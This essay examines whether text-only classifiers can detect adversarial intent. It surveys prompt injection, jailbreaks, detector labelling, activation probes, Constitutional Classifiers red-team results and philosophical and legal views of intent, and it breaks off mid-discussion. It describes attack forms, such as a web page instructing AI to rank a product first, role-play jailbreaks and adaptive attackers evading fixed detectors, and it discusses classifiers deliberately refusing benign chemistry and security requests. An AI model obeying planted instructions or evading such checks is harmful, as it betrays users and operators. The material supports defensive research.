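# Whether classifiers can infer adversarial intent from text alone

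## Intent, text and how detectors are scored

Companies that run AI systems often screen incoming messages with a classifier, a program that labels each message as harmless or as an attack. Many of these classifiers are text-only, meaning they use the words of the message and no information about who sent it or what happened before. Operators mostly want to detect adversarial intent, which is the author's aim to make a system act against the interests of its owner or user, or to make a person act against their own. Researchers disagree about whether the words alone carry enough information for that. An operator who trusts a poor detector either lets attacks through or turns honest people away.

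The problem comes up in three settings, which differ in who deceives whom.

An injected instruction, or prompt injection, is a command that someone with no authority over an AI system places in material the system reads, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to compare kettles, and one shop has put a line on its page telling AI systems to rank its kettle first. The shopper's request is honest, but the shop deceives the assistant, and the shopper gets bad advice.

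A jailbreak is a prompt in which a user tries to get a model to do what its safety rules forbid. For example, when a chatbot for schoolchildren refuses to swear, a pupil might ask it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. If this works, the pupil has arguably deceived the model, and the operator is embarrassed. With a more dangerous request, the victims may be people outside the conversation.

Fraud doesn't require an AI system, though one may serve as the filter. For example, a scammer posing as a courier texts someone about a waiting parcel and asks for a small redelivery fee. The recipient is both the person deceived and the person who loses money.

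Papers use the term "prompt injection" differently. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "direct" prompt injection when a user attacks a system through their own prompt. This usage overlaps with jailbreaking and changes the attacker to the user.

### What a detector can find

A detector's alarm can reflect any of four things. The first is the author's aim, which is a fact about a person. The second is harmful content, which depends on what an answer would enable, whoever asks. The third is a known attack pattern, meaning that the text resembles attacks someone has already collected. The fourth is a breach of authority, meaning that the text contains a command from a source with no standing to give it.

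Any of these can easily be present without the others. A security teacher who pastes an old jailbreak into lecture notes reproduces the attack pattern without attacking anyone. The line on the kettle page asks for nothing harmful in itself, and the shop's owner could properly give the same order to the shop's own sales assistant. It is a problem because of who gives the order and whose assistant receives it. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, makes dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The parcel message has an adversarial author, but its content is bland and includes no command to any machine.

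Jia and colleagues argue that most existing detectors of injected instructions treat any instruction in outside data as malicious, even though some are welcome. For example, a writing assistant may call a grammar checker that returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". Their own detector sorts inputs into those that try to override the task, those whose instructions fit the task, and those with no instructions. It needs the text of the task as well as the text under inspection, because it has to judge whether the instructions conflict with the task.

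### What the labels stand for

Classifiers learn from labelled examples, so a detector's real target is whatever its labels stand for. Few labels stand for the author's aim.

Many of the labels used to score detectors mark harmful content. The dataset behind *WildGuard* (2024), a moderation model that later researchers have built on, has up to three yes-or-no labels for each exchange: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the assistant refuses, and whether the response is harmful. It doesn't record what the user wanted. The language model GPT-4 supplied the harmfulness label for 9,491 of the prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) relied on cybersecurity experts to curate and label its short prompts, including harmless ones that look like attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. Experts produce better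 labels, but they are still judging the request rather than the person who wrote it.

Other labels effectively record whether a text came from a collection of attacks. Meta trained *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a pair of small detectors for jailbreaks and injected instructions, on a large corpus of known attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets, about 105,000 samples, and used one malicious label for harmful requests, jailbreaks, injected instructions and attempts to extract hidden system information. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so the label of any sample in them depends only on which dataset it came from.

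With injected instructions, researchers can know the right label because they planted the instruction themselves. For *PRISM* (2026), annotators marked an instruction as adversarial if it came from an attacker or from a system designer who meant to deceive the user. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) assigned labels mechanically, by running the same tool call in a clean environment and in one containing the injection, then comparing the outputs. Its earlier method, which searched the outputs for the injected string, had marked every instance of one attack as benign because the software re-wrapped the text. These labels are about as reliable as labels get, but they record provenance, meaning where a piece of text came from and what authority its source has. A text-only classifier has to guess that from the wording.

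*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) labels each prompt "by the intent of the inserted clause". In practice, the label depends on the kind of request. A clause that asks for the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) counts as malicious wherever it appears. Harmless clauses in the dataset reuse verbs typical of attacks, such as *ignore* and *override*, which at least prevents a detector from succeeding on vocabulary alone.

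A few projects try to label the user's aim. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) instructs raters to consider the likely intent of a request even when it looks innocent. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators read only the prompt and write a sentence on what the user wanted. The study used 1,275 difficult prompts, which a set of classifiers had rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Annotators agreed on whether a prompt was harmful with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their verdicts matched the dataset's original labels for 72% of prompts.

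Those figures would probably be better on ordinary traffic, since the prompts were deliberately hard. A more serious problem is that nobody could check the annotators' judgments against the truth. The prompts came from the WildGuard data, much of which is synthetic, so many of them may never have had a real user whose intent could be judged.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) includes purpose in its labelling rule. A dual-use technique such as network scanning counts as harmful only when someone uses it for an offensive or malicious end. A language model applies a written policy to each stretch of a conversation, and leaves a stretch unlabelled when different readings of it lead to different verdicts. The labels therefore reflect purpose only as far as a model can infer it from the transcript.

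*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of add-on "skills" for AI agents, lets labellers mark a record as uncertain rather than guess. It reserves the malicious label for records whose source supports a finding of intentional or unauthorised behaviour, and has separate labels for vulnerable and dual-use cases. Of 182,699 records, 8,779 are labelled malicious and 29,840 uncertain.

### From a text to a decision

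Of the common designs that work on the text itself, a small fine-tuned text classifier takes the least compute. Engineers take a network that has already learned general patterns of language and adjust it on labelled examples until it gives attacks high scores and harmless messages low ones. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, one such classifier, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It accepts up to 512 tokens (word pieces) at a time, so longer texts must be split into segments. In Meta's own example, a greeting scores 0.001 and an obvious attack scores 1.000.

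A language model can also act as a judge. The operator writes a prompt that describes what counts as an attack, appends the message, and has a program extract the verdict from the model's reply. Such a judge typically returns a yes or a no without a score, so the wording of the prompt, rather than a threshold, determines how readily it flags messages. Fomin tried four wordings on the same messages. One caught 11% of the injected instructions, with false alarms on 1.4% of harmless messages, while another caught 93%, with false alarms on 18.9%.

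An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state while the model processes a text. For each token the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe multiplies each token's activations x by a list of learned weights w, averages the results over all n tokens, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

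score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system treats the message as an attack. Some more elaborate probes weight certain tokens more heavily than others. Others, such as the one from Alfano and colleagues, keep a running memory and so produce a new score at every token.

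Probes need little extra compute because they reuse what the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs uses less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model acting as classifier. They also built a cascade, which accepts the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of messages to the language model gave fewer errors than either detector alone, though with wide error bars.

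A probe uses a model's internal activations, which are a function of the text the model takes in. If an honest sender and a dishonest one type the same words in the same context, the probe receives the same numbers, so it can't distinguish the two senders.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved the general point for linguistic properties such as parts of speech: a model's representation of a sentence cannot hold more information about the property than the sentence does. Their proof rests on the data-processing inequality, which applies just as well to an author's aim. Write A for the aim, X for the text and f(X) for the activations, and let I stand for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

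I(A; f(X)) ≤ I(A; X)

This is a limit on what anyone could extract with perfect knowledge of the statistics, and real detectors fall far short of it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, point out that a learner with finite data may get more from a processed representation than from the raw sentence, because the information is easier to extract. So a probe can beat a text classifier in practice. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful stretches of conversation, against 72.7% for a language model given the text, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The probe had no extra facts about the sender, but it had trained on many examples labelled under the same policy, which may explain part of the gap.

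### Counting errors

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 messages, of which 200 are attacks. The base rate, the share of messages that are attacks, is 20%. The counts below are invented.

| Score | Attacks | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 180 | 40 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 15 | 160 |
| Below 0.3 | 5 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the detector flags 220 messages. Its detection rate (or true-positive rate), the share of attacks it flags, is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 40 out of 800, or 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are attacks, is 180 out of 220, or about 82%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the detection rate to 97.5%, but it also raises the false-positive rate to 25% and reduces precision to about 49%. Precision also falls as attacks get rarer, even if the detector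 stays the same.

AUC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless message, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The messages in the table form 160,000 pairs of one attack and one harmless message. The attack is in the higher band in 145,800 pairs and in the same band in 12,600. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.95.

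A detector with a high AUC ranks attacks above harmless prompts well overall, but it can still perform poorly at a particular threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that a detector with an AUC of 0.942 on one family of jailbreaks caught only 11.4% of them at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The attacks it missed scored just below that threshold, so a slightly looser one, which flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, caught every attack.

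Someone has to choose the detector's threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues use a standard method, which is to score a set of harmless messages and set the threshold so that only the permitted share, say 5%, scores above it. This works as long as later traffic resembles that set. When they set the threshold with curated prompts, the same detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the underlying model. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. That ratio is a judgement about which errors the operator can tolerate, and it can't be derived from data.

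All these figures depend on where the attacks came from. A static test set is a fixed list of known attacks written without regard to the detector under test. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the detector. Static tests measure how many of the known attacks a detector catches, and both Fomin and Tehabsim and colleagues state that their results do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts. Kramár and colleagues call one of their datasets "adaptive red teaming", but it is effectively a static test because, in the version they chose, a model rewrites each attack once with no feedback from the detector.

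### Four views

People who build and study these detectors hold roughly four views. Some think text is enough in practice, because attackers have to ask for what they want, which leaves traces in their wording, and a well-trained classifier can catch most of them with tolerable downsides. Others answer that text does not determine intent, because people with opposite aims can send the same message. A view common among security researchers is that an attacker who can keep trying will get past any fixed detector, however well it does on known attacks. Others would instead judge what the system is about to output, the user's history, or records of where each piece of text came from. Someone can hold more than one of these views, for example by thinking that text is enough to catch careless attackers while expecting a patient one to get through.

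## The view that text is enough in practice

People who hold this view argue that an attacker's message can't be wholly innocent, because a wholly innocent message would get the attacker nothing. A scammer, a jailbreaker or someone planting instructions in a web page can hide who they are, but each still has to get a message to the system that works.

The programmer Paul Graham made an early version of this argument about junk email in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). He wrote that spammers had got round every other barrier, but "they have to deliver their message, whatever it is". He argued that they could not get round software that recognised the message.

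His own filter was simple. He collected about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 ordinary ones, counted how often each word occurred in each pile, and worked out from the counts how likely an email containing that word was to be spam. For a new email, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities p lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / ( p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₁₅) )

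Two words with spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 would give a combined probability of 0.9997 on their own. Words that rarely occur in spam lower the result just as strongly, so one suspicious word doesn't get an innocent email marked as spam. Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. He trained and tested the filter on his own mail. The filter also counted words in the email headers, which include addresses and server names, so it used some information about the senders and wasn't strictly text-only.

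Graham expected spammers to adapt. If they misspell a telltale word, the filter soon learns the misspelling, which is better evidence than the original because honest people don't use it. To get through reliably, spam would have to look like the user's ordinary mail, which leaves little room for a sales pitch. Spam at the time drew at best 15 responses per million messages, so a duller pitch could easily make it unprofitable. Lawrence (2002), in *Anti-spam "killer app"?*, objected on a mailing list that the filter only pushes spammers to write spam that looks more like real mail. Graham could accept that, since his point was that this change costs spammers money.

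A jailbreaker is arguably more constrained than a spammer, because the prompt has to convey a forbidden request to a model and the answer has to come back in a form the attacker can use. If the guarded model can understand the request, a classifier of similar ability should be able to understand it from the same text. But operators want classifiers that are much cheaper to run than the models they guard, and a less capable classifier may miss requests that the guarded model understands.

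### Classifiers trained from written rules

Much of the best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's published tests of its own defences for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of these defences, which was meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field and in effect removes the model's safeguards.

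Training starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is permitted and what is restricted. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and restrict purifying controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions that cover all the categories, then answers them. The engineers translate and paraphrase this material, disguise some of it with known jailbreak techniques, and have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They then fine-tune language models on the result, together with a large pool of harmless text. In the first generation, one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer, updating its score at every token so it could cut the answer off partway.

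Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, of whom they estimate 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody submitted one that drew out all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a usable product. A later version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, cut the success rate of a large set of generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That version faced automated tests rather than the paid attackers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

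Sharma and colleagues found that a Claude model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of a sample of prompts from the paid attackers. Adding a classifier that saw only the prompt cut this to 2%, and adding the one that read the answer cut it to 0.5%, so most of the improvement came from reading the prompt alone. Larger classifiers also resisted jailbreaks better, as one would expect if the main weakness is the small size of the classifier.

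### Reading the answer with the question

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system after testers found attacks in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on its own. Their first change was an "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the answer as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. The classifier gets no information about who is asking, but it reads more than the attacker's message, so it goes somewhat beyond a strictly text-only classifier.

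The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a classifier about a third of the size passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to the large one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the engineers can make that stage very sensitive.

In the final version, a linear probe on the guarded model's activations takes over the first stage. During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word can't get a whole answer blocked. A further difficulty is that the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If every position counted equally, training would penalise the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the position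 t in the text the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ/T) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/T)

where zₜ is the averaged score at that position, before conversion to a probability, the sum runs over all positions s, and T controls how far the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Positions where the probe sees no harm get almost no weight, so it can pass the harmless opening at little cost. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight and a heavy penalty.

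When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a fine-tuned classifier reads the exchange as well, and the system adds the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe combined with a text classifier let fewer attacks through than two text classifiers combined. This is probably because the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the classifier could correct some of each other's mistakes. The final system passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and needs about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier.

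### What the red-teamers found

To test each version, Cunningham and colleagues gave outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) access to the guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded each answer against a list of facts that an unguarded model supplies, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. An attack that got answers to six or more questions was classed as a high-risk vulnerability. Because red-teamers tested some versions far more than others, the main measure is vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

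| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | Rate per thousand | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The rates fall steadily, but they are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the oldest, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Pooling the last three rows strengthens the case for the newer designs, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. For the last two systems, the contest organisers also replaced four of the eight questions, showed the red-teamers sample questions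 with their grading lists, and raised the reward for universal attacks. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so they don't explain the improvement.

The refusal rate for the final system comes from a month in which it scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. It flagged 0.05% of queries, including any real attacks, so it would have wrongly refused at most 500 in every million. How many of the 500 flagged queries would be real attacks depends on how common attacks are. The rate is also an average across all users, and chemistry students would probably face more wrongful refusals than it suggests. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues note that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

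No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system, defined as one that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak therefore shows what its participants could do in the time they spent, and better-equipped attackers may do more.

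The results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. When Anthropic published the first generation, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was disappointed that the contest was limited to universal jailbreaks, since a partial one would also expose a worrying gap. The later measure partly addresses this by requiring only six answers out of eight, though an attack that extracts three still doesn't count.

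Anthropic has since reported similar results for a more capable model, Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with classifiers covering areas including cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US and British governments and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak. None was known as of 1 July. Anthropic writes that someone will probably find one eventually. Its stated goal is to make broad jailbreaks expensive and to catch the successful ones by monitoring.

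### Keeping up with jailbreaks in circulation

Most people who try a jailbreak copy it from a website or forum, and defenders can copy it too. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a classifier that reads only the prompt can keep up with the jailbreaks in circulation.

Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a website where users posted and voted on templates. The researchers drew ten templates for each day, favouring those that were popular or rising fast, and attached a different harmful question to each. They then fine-tuned a small language model on the first month of data and ran it on the other nine. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over that time, as new templates replaced old ones.

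Their remedy resembles Graham's. Every week the classifier labels the new prompts, adds them to its training data as though the labels were correct, and trains again. No human labels anything after the first month.

| Detector | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
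| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Retraining the classifier each week on its own labels didn't cause errors to build up, because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's classifier to label this week's prompts almost perfectly. But with one week of initial data instead of a month, weekly self-training caught only 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly worse than not retraining at all.

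These results are very good for the situation Piet and colleagues set up, in which attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the voting site used only 76 distinct templates, so much of the task was recognising templates the classifier had already seen. This is a fair model of attackers who copy popular jailbreaks, but a poor one of attackers who devise new ones. When Piet and colleagues tried two automated attack methods absent from the data, the retrained classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers. For such cases, they propose a second monitor that runs a suspected jailbreak on a model and examines the output. It caught 51% and 79%, but it depends on the model's response as well as the text.

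### Known attacks and their harmless neighbours

Researchers who publish jailbreaks usually test them on models without the safety filters that companies add. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ten published attack techniques through six filters, checking the prompt and, where the filter allowed it, the answer. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter.

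That finding is weaker than it sounds, because no operator knows beforehand which filter will catch the next attack, and running all six combines their false alarms. The results for individual filters are more useful. When the attacks targeted GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, asked to act as a judge, let through at most 4% of the prompts from any technique. LlamaGuard, a cheaper model that Meta fine-tuned to recognise categories of harm, let through between 3% and 48%, depending on the technique.

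Xin and colleagues also used an unusually demanding test for false alarms. They paired each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and neither contained a jailbreak. One harmless request was for a tutorial on how bomb technology had developed over recent decades.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests on the same topics flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
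| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 as judge | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard, an earlier version of the Meta detector described above, flagged everything, so its perfect detection rate is worthless here. The other filters distinguish most harmful requests from harmless ones about the same subject, which keyword matching could not do. Their false-positive rates are still at least a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for all traffic. That doesn't make the filters a hundred times worse, because ordinary traffic is mostly about recipes, homework and code, and few of those messages come near a restricted topic.

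### Content and aims

That difference leads to the main objection to using these results as evidence about intent, which is that a system could reach every figure in the first table above without learning anything about users' aims. Anthropic's classifiers label content in a few dangerous fields, so a toxicologist and a poisoner who ask for the same restricted procedure get the same refusal. A restricted procedure is much easier to recognise than a poisoner, because experts can write down what the procedure involves.

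Defenders mostly grant this and reply that an operator doesn't need to know a user's intent. Graham didn't need to know the spammer's motives because his scheme defined spam as whatever the user deleted as spam. Similarly, an operator who wants to keep weapons instructions from circulating can refuse everyone who asks for them, and will lose a few honest customers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company expected to block many legitimate biologists but went ahead because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Users whose requests trigger the classifier still get an answer from a less capable model, which makes the block less disruptive.

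Defenders can also answer that some wording does reveal an aim. Sharma and colleagues train their prompt classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication with the model. Few people need to disguise a harmless question, so someone who disguises one has probably realised that the model would refuse the plain version. This seems right for many jailbreaks, although the person may be a curious teenager or a paid tester rather than a poisoner. It doesn't help when someone makes a harmful request in the plain words an honest person would use.

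Cybersecurity is a harder case than weapons because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, which creates a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A narrow jailbreak may then get into the margin without reaching anything harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, knowing it would frustrate users.

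The US government restricted access to the model three days after its release, having learned that researchers at Amazon had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, argued that the requests were defensive ones that people who repair software make every day, and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic agreed that the work was routine defence but still trained a new classifier. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

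Where honest and hostile requests overlap this much, the classifier got safer partly by refusing more requests from honest people. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations it trusts. It chooses them based on who they are, which no classifier could infer from their prompts.

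## The view that text does not determine intent

Suppose a home carer asks a chatbot which common painkillers are dangerous for someone on blood thinners, because she looks after a man who is on them. Another user, who wants to harm his aunt, types the same question word for word. A text-only classifier has to give both messages the same label, so it either blocks the carer's question or allows the nephew's.

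More training data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the two messages don't differ in anything the classifier can read. Randomizing the decision wouldn't help either. If the classifier flags the question with probability r, it errs on the carer with probability r and on the nephew with probability 1 − r, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

The operator can still choose which error to make. If one sender in a thousand is hostile, refusing everyone makes sense only if helping that sender is worse than turning away the 999 honest ones. That may well be true for questions about weapons, but it is probably false for questions about painkillers, which a pharmacist would answer for anyone.

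People who think text is enough in practice can accept all of this and still say it rarely matters, because few attackers can get what they want by sending a message an honest person would send. The nephew can, unlike Graham's spammer, because he wants the answer to the carer's question. The disagreement is largely about how many attackers are like the nephew.

Researchers can fairly easily construct queries that fit both an innocent and a malicious motive. *Let Them Down Easy!* used a language model to write neutral queries and give each one a motive of each kind. One query asks for classic jokes. The innocent user is a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, and the malicious user wants to rework the jokes to offend particular groups. Six people checked the motives, and the researchers kept 45 queries for which at least five of the six agreed. The queries cover offensive language, dangerous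 topics, false information and privacy, so the problem isn't confined to one subject. Because the researchers designed the queries to look neutral, they don't show how often real attackers can get what they want by asking neutral questions.

### What people mean and what they want

This argument relies on distinctions that philosophers drew long before classifiers existed. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) argued that, roughly, a person means something by an utterance when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. He contrasted this with someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect its owner. That person has an aim but doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, because the plan doesn't depend on the detective recognising the aim, and would fail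 if the detective did.

A scammer who poses as a courier and texts that a parcel is waiting and a fee is due means this in Grice's sense, just as an honest courier sending the same text would. The scammer also intends to keep the money and must hide this aim. Grice excludes such further aims from meaning. If a speaker tells someone something to get him to act, the desired action is not part of what the speaker meant. A classifier could therefore interpret a message as accurately as any reader and still have no access to the aim that makes it fraud.

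Speech-act theory, which studies what people do by speaking, separates the content of an utterance from its force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. A listener who understands every word may still not know which. Grammar doesn't determine the force either. Someone who overhears "shut the door" can't conclude that anyone has given an order, because the speaker may have been saying "I intend to shut the door". Detectors of injected instructions face the same difficulty with the imperatives in an ordinary manual.

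L. Jonathan Cohen objected in 1964 that meaning often does determine force. He argued that the meaning of "I promise to read that novel" guarantees that whoever says it has promised. The encyclopedia's answer is that a person who says this while asleep hasn't promised anything. Even when the words and the setting do make something a promise, it may be insincere, as when someone promises to come to lunch with no intention of going. A listener can therefore identify the act correctly and still be wrong about what the speaker intends. Similarly, a classifier can correctly recognise a request for a network scanner without knowing whose network the user intends to scan.

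*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) describes a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the two lists contain exactly the same items by the time the men reach the checkout. If the shopper's list doesn't match his trolley, he has put the wrong things in the trolley, whereas a mismatch with the detective's list means the detective has written down the wrong things. The lists serve different purposes, and nobody could discover this by comparing them.

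Anscombe also describes a man pumping poisoned water into the tank that supplies a house. He is moving his arm, pumping water, filling the tank and poisoning the inhabitants, and she treats these as descriptions of a single action. An action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Oedipus intentionally struck a man but didn't intentionally strike his father. If the man at the pump doesn't know about the poison, he isn't poisoning anyone intentionally. If he does know, but says that he didn't care and was only doing his job, the case is harder, and Anscombe asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by stating them. A user who adds "this is for a security course" to a request raises a similar question, because the statement is some evidence of intent but comes from the person who has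 the most to gain from it.

Anscombe holds that calling an action intentional does not report an extra feature it had at the time. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, reads her as arguing that an agent's physical state at the moment of acting is only contingently connected with what the agent is intentionally doing. If that reading is right, even a perfect recording of someone's hands on the keyboard wouldn't settle whether they were checking a prescription or planning a poisoning, and the text they typed is only a small part of such a recording.

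Both philosophers still thought that we can know other people's intentions. Anscombe held that to learn what a man intends, we should first consider what he actually does, rather than look only into his mind. She thought we can usually tell what people are doing, and therefore much of what they intend, just by watching them. Grice held that we presume people intend what their words normally convey unless we have a good reason to think otherwise, and that we use context to resolve doubts. For example, a man who calls for a pump at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. But the listener in that example can see the fire, while a classifier that reads one message has very little information about the situation around it.

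A classifier that sees only the text can't ask the writer questions. Anscombe distinguishes a prediction from an expression of intention by how the speaker would justify it. Speaks illustrates this with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam", which is a prediction if the student explains that she has failed all the others, and an expression of intention if she explains that she wants to annoy her parents. A chatbot could ask users why they made a request, which would probably help when an honest user had worded it badly, but a hostile user would prepare an answer.

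### Threats in court

American courts have had to decide whether a person can be guilty because of how others read his words. In *Elonis v. U.S.* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Anthony Elonis, who began posting violent verses on Facebook after his wife left him. He often added that they were fictitious, and told another user that the writing was therapeutic. His wife and co-workers testified that the posts frightened them. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take the posts as serious threats. The prosecutor argued that it didn't matter what Elonis thought, and the jury convicted him on four of five counts.

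The justices reversed the judgment. They reasoned that whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys, but whether its author has committed a crime also depends on his state of mind. An anonymous letter that announces a killing is a threat even if the author wrongly believes that the recipient will take it as a joke. The mental state requirement is met if the author sent the message in order to threaten or knew that others would see it as a threat. Convicting people based only on how a reasonable person would react would punish negligence, and the U.S. Supreme Court has long been reluctant to read criminal statutes that way.

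Much of the evidence in the case also lay outside the words. One post adapted a comedian's sketch about how it is illegal to say you want to kill the president, keeping much of the wording but replacing the president with Elonis's wife. The post also gave accurate details of her house, but a stranger reading the text couldn't have known they were accurate. Elonis had earlier lost his job over a photograph of him holding a toy knife to a co-worker's neck, with the caption "I wish". A text-only classifier would have received only the caption.

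The ruling left open whether recklessness was enough for a conviction, and the same court took up that question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over two years, Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician who never replied, and he opened new accounts when she blocked him. Some of the messages were plainly hostile. Another told her that staying in "cyber life" would kill her. The Chief Justice read that one aloud at the hearing and joked that he might have said the same thing. The message was much more alarming to someone who had already received hundreds of others.

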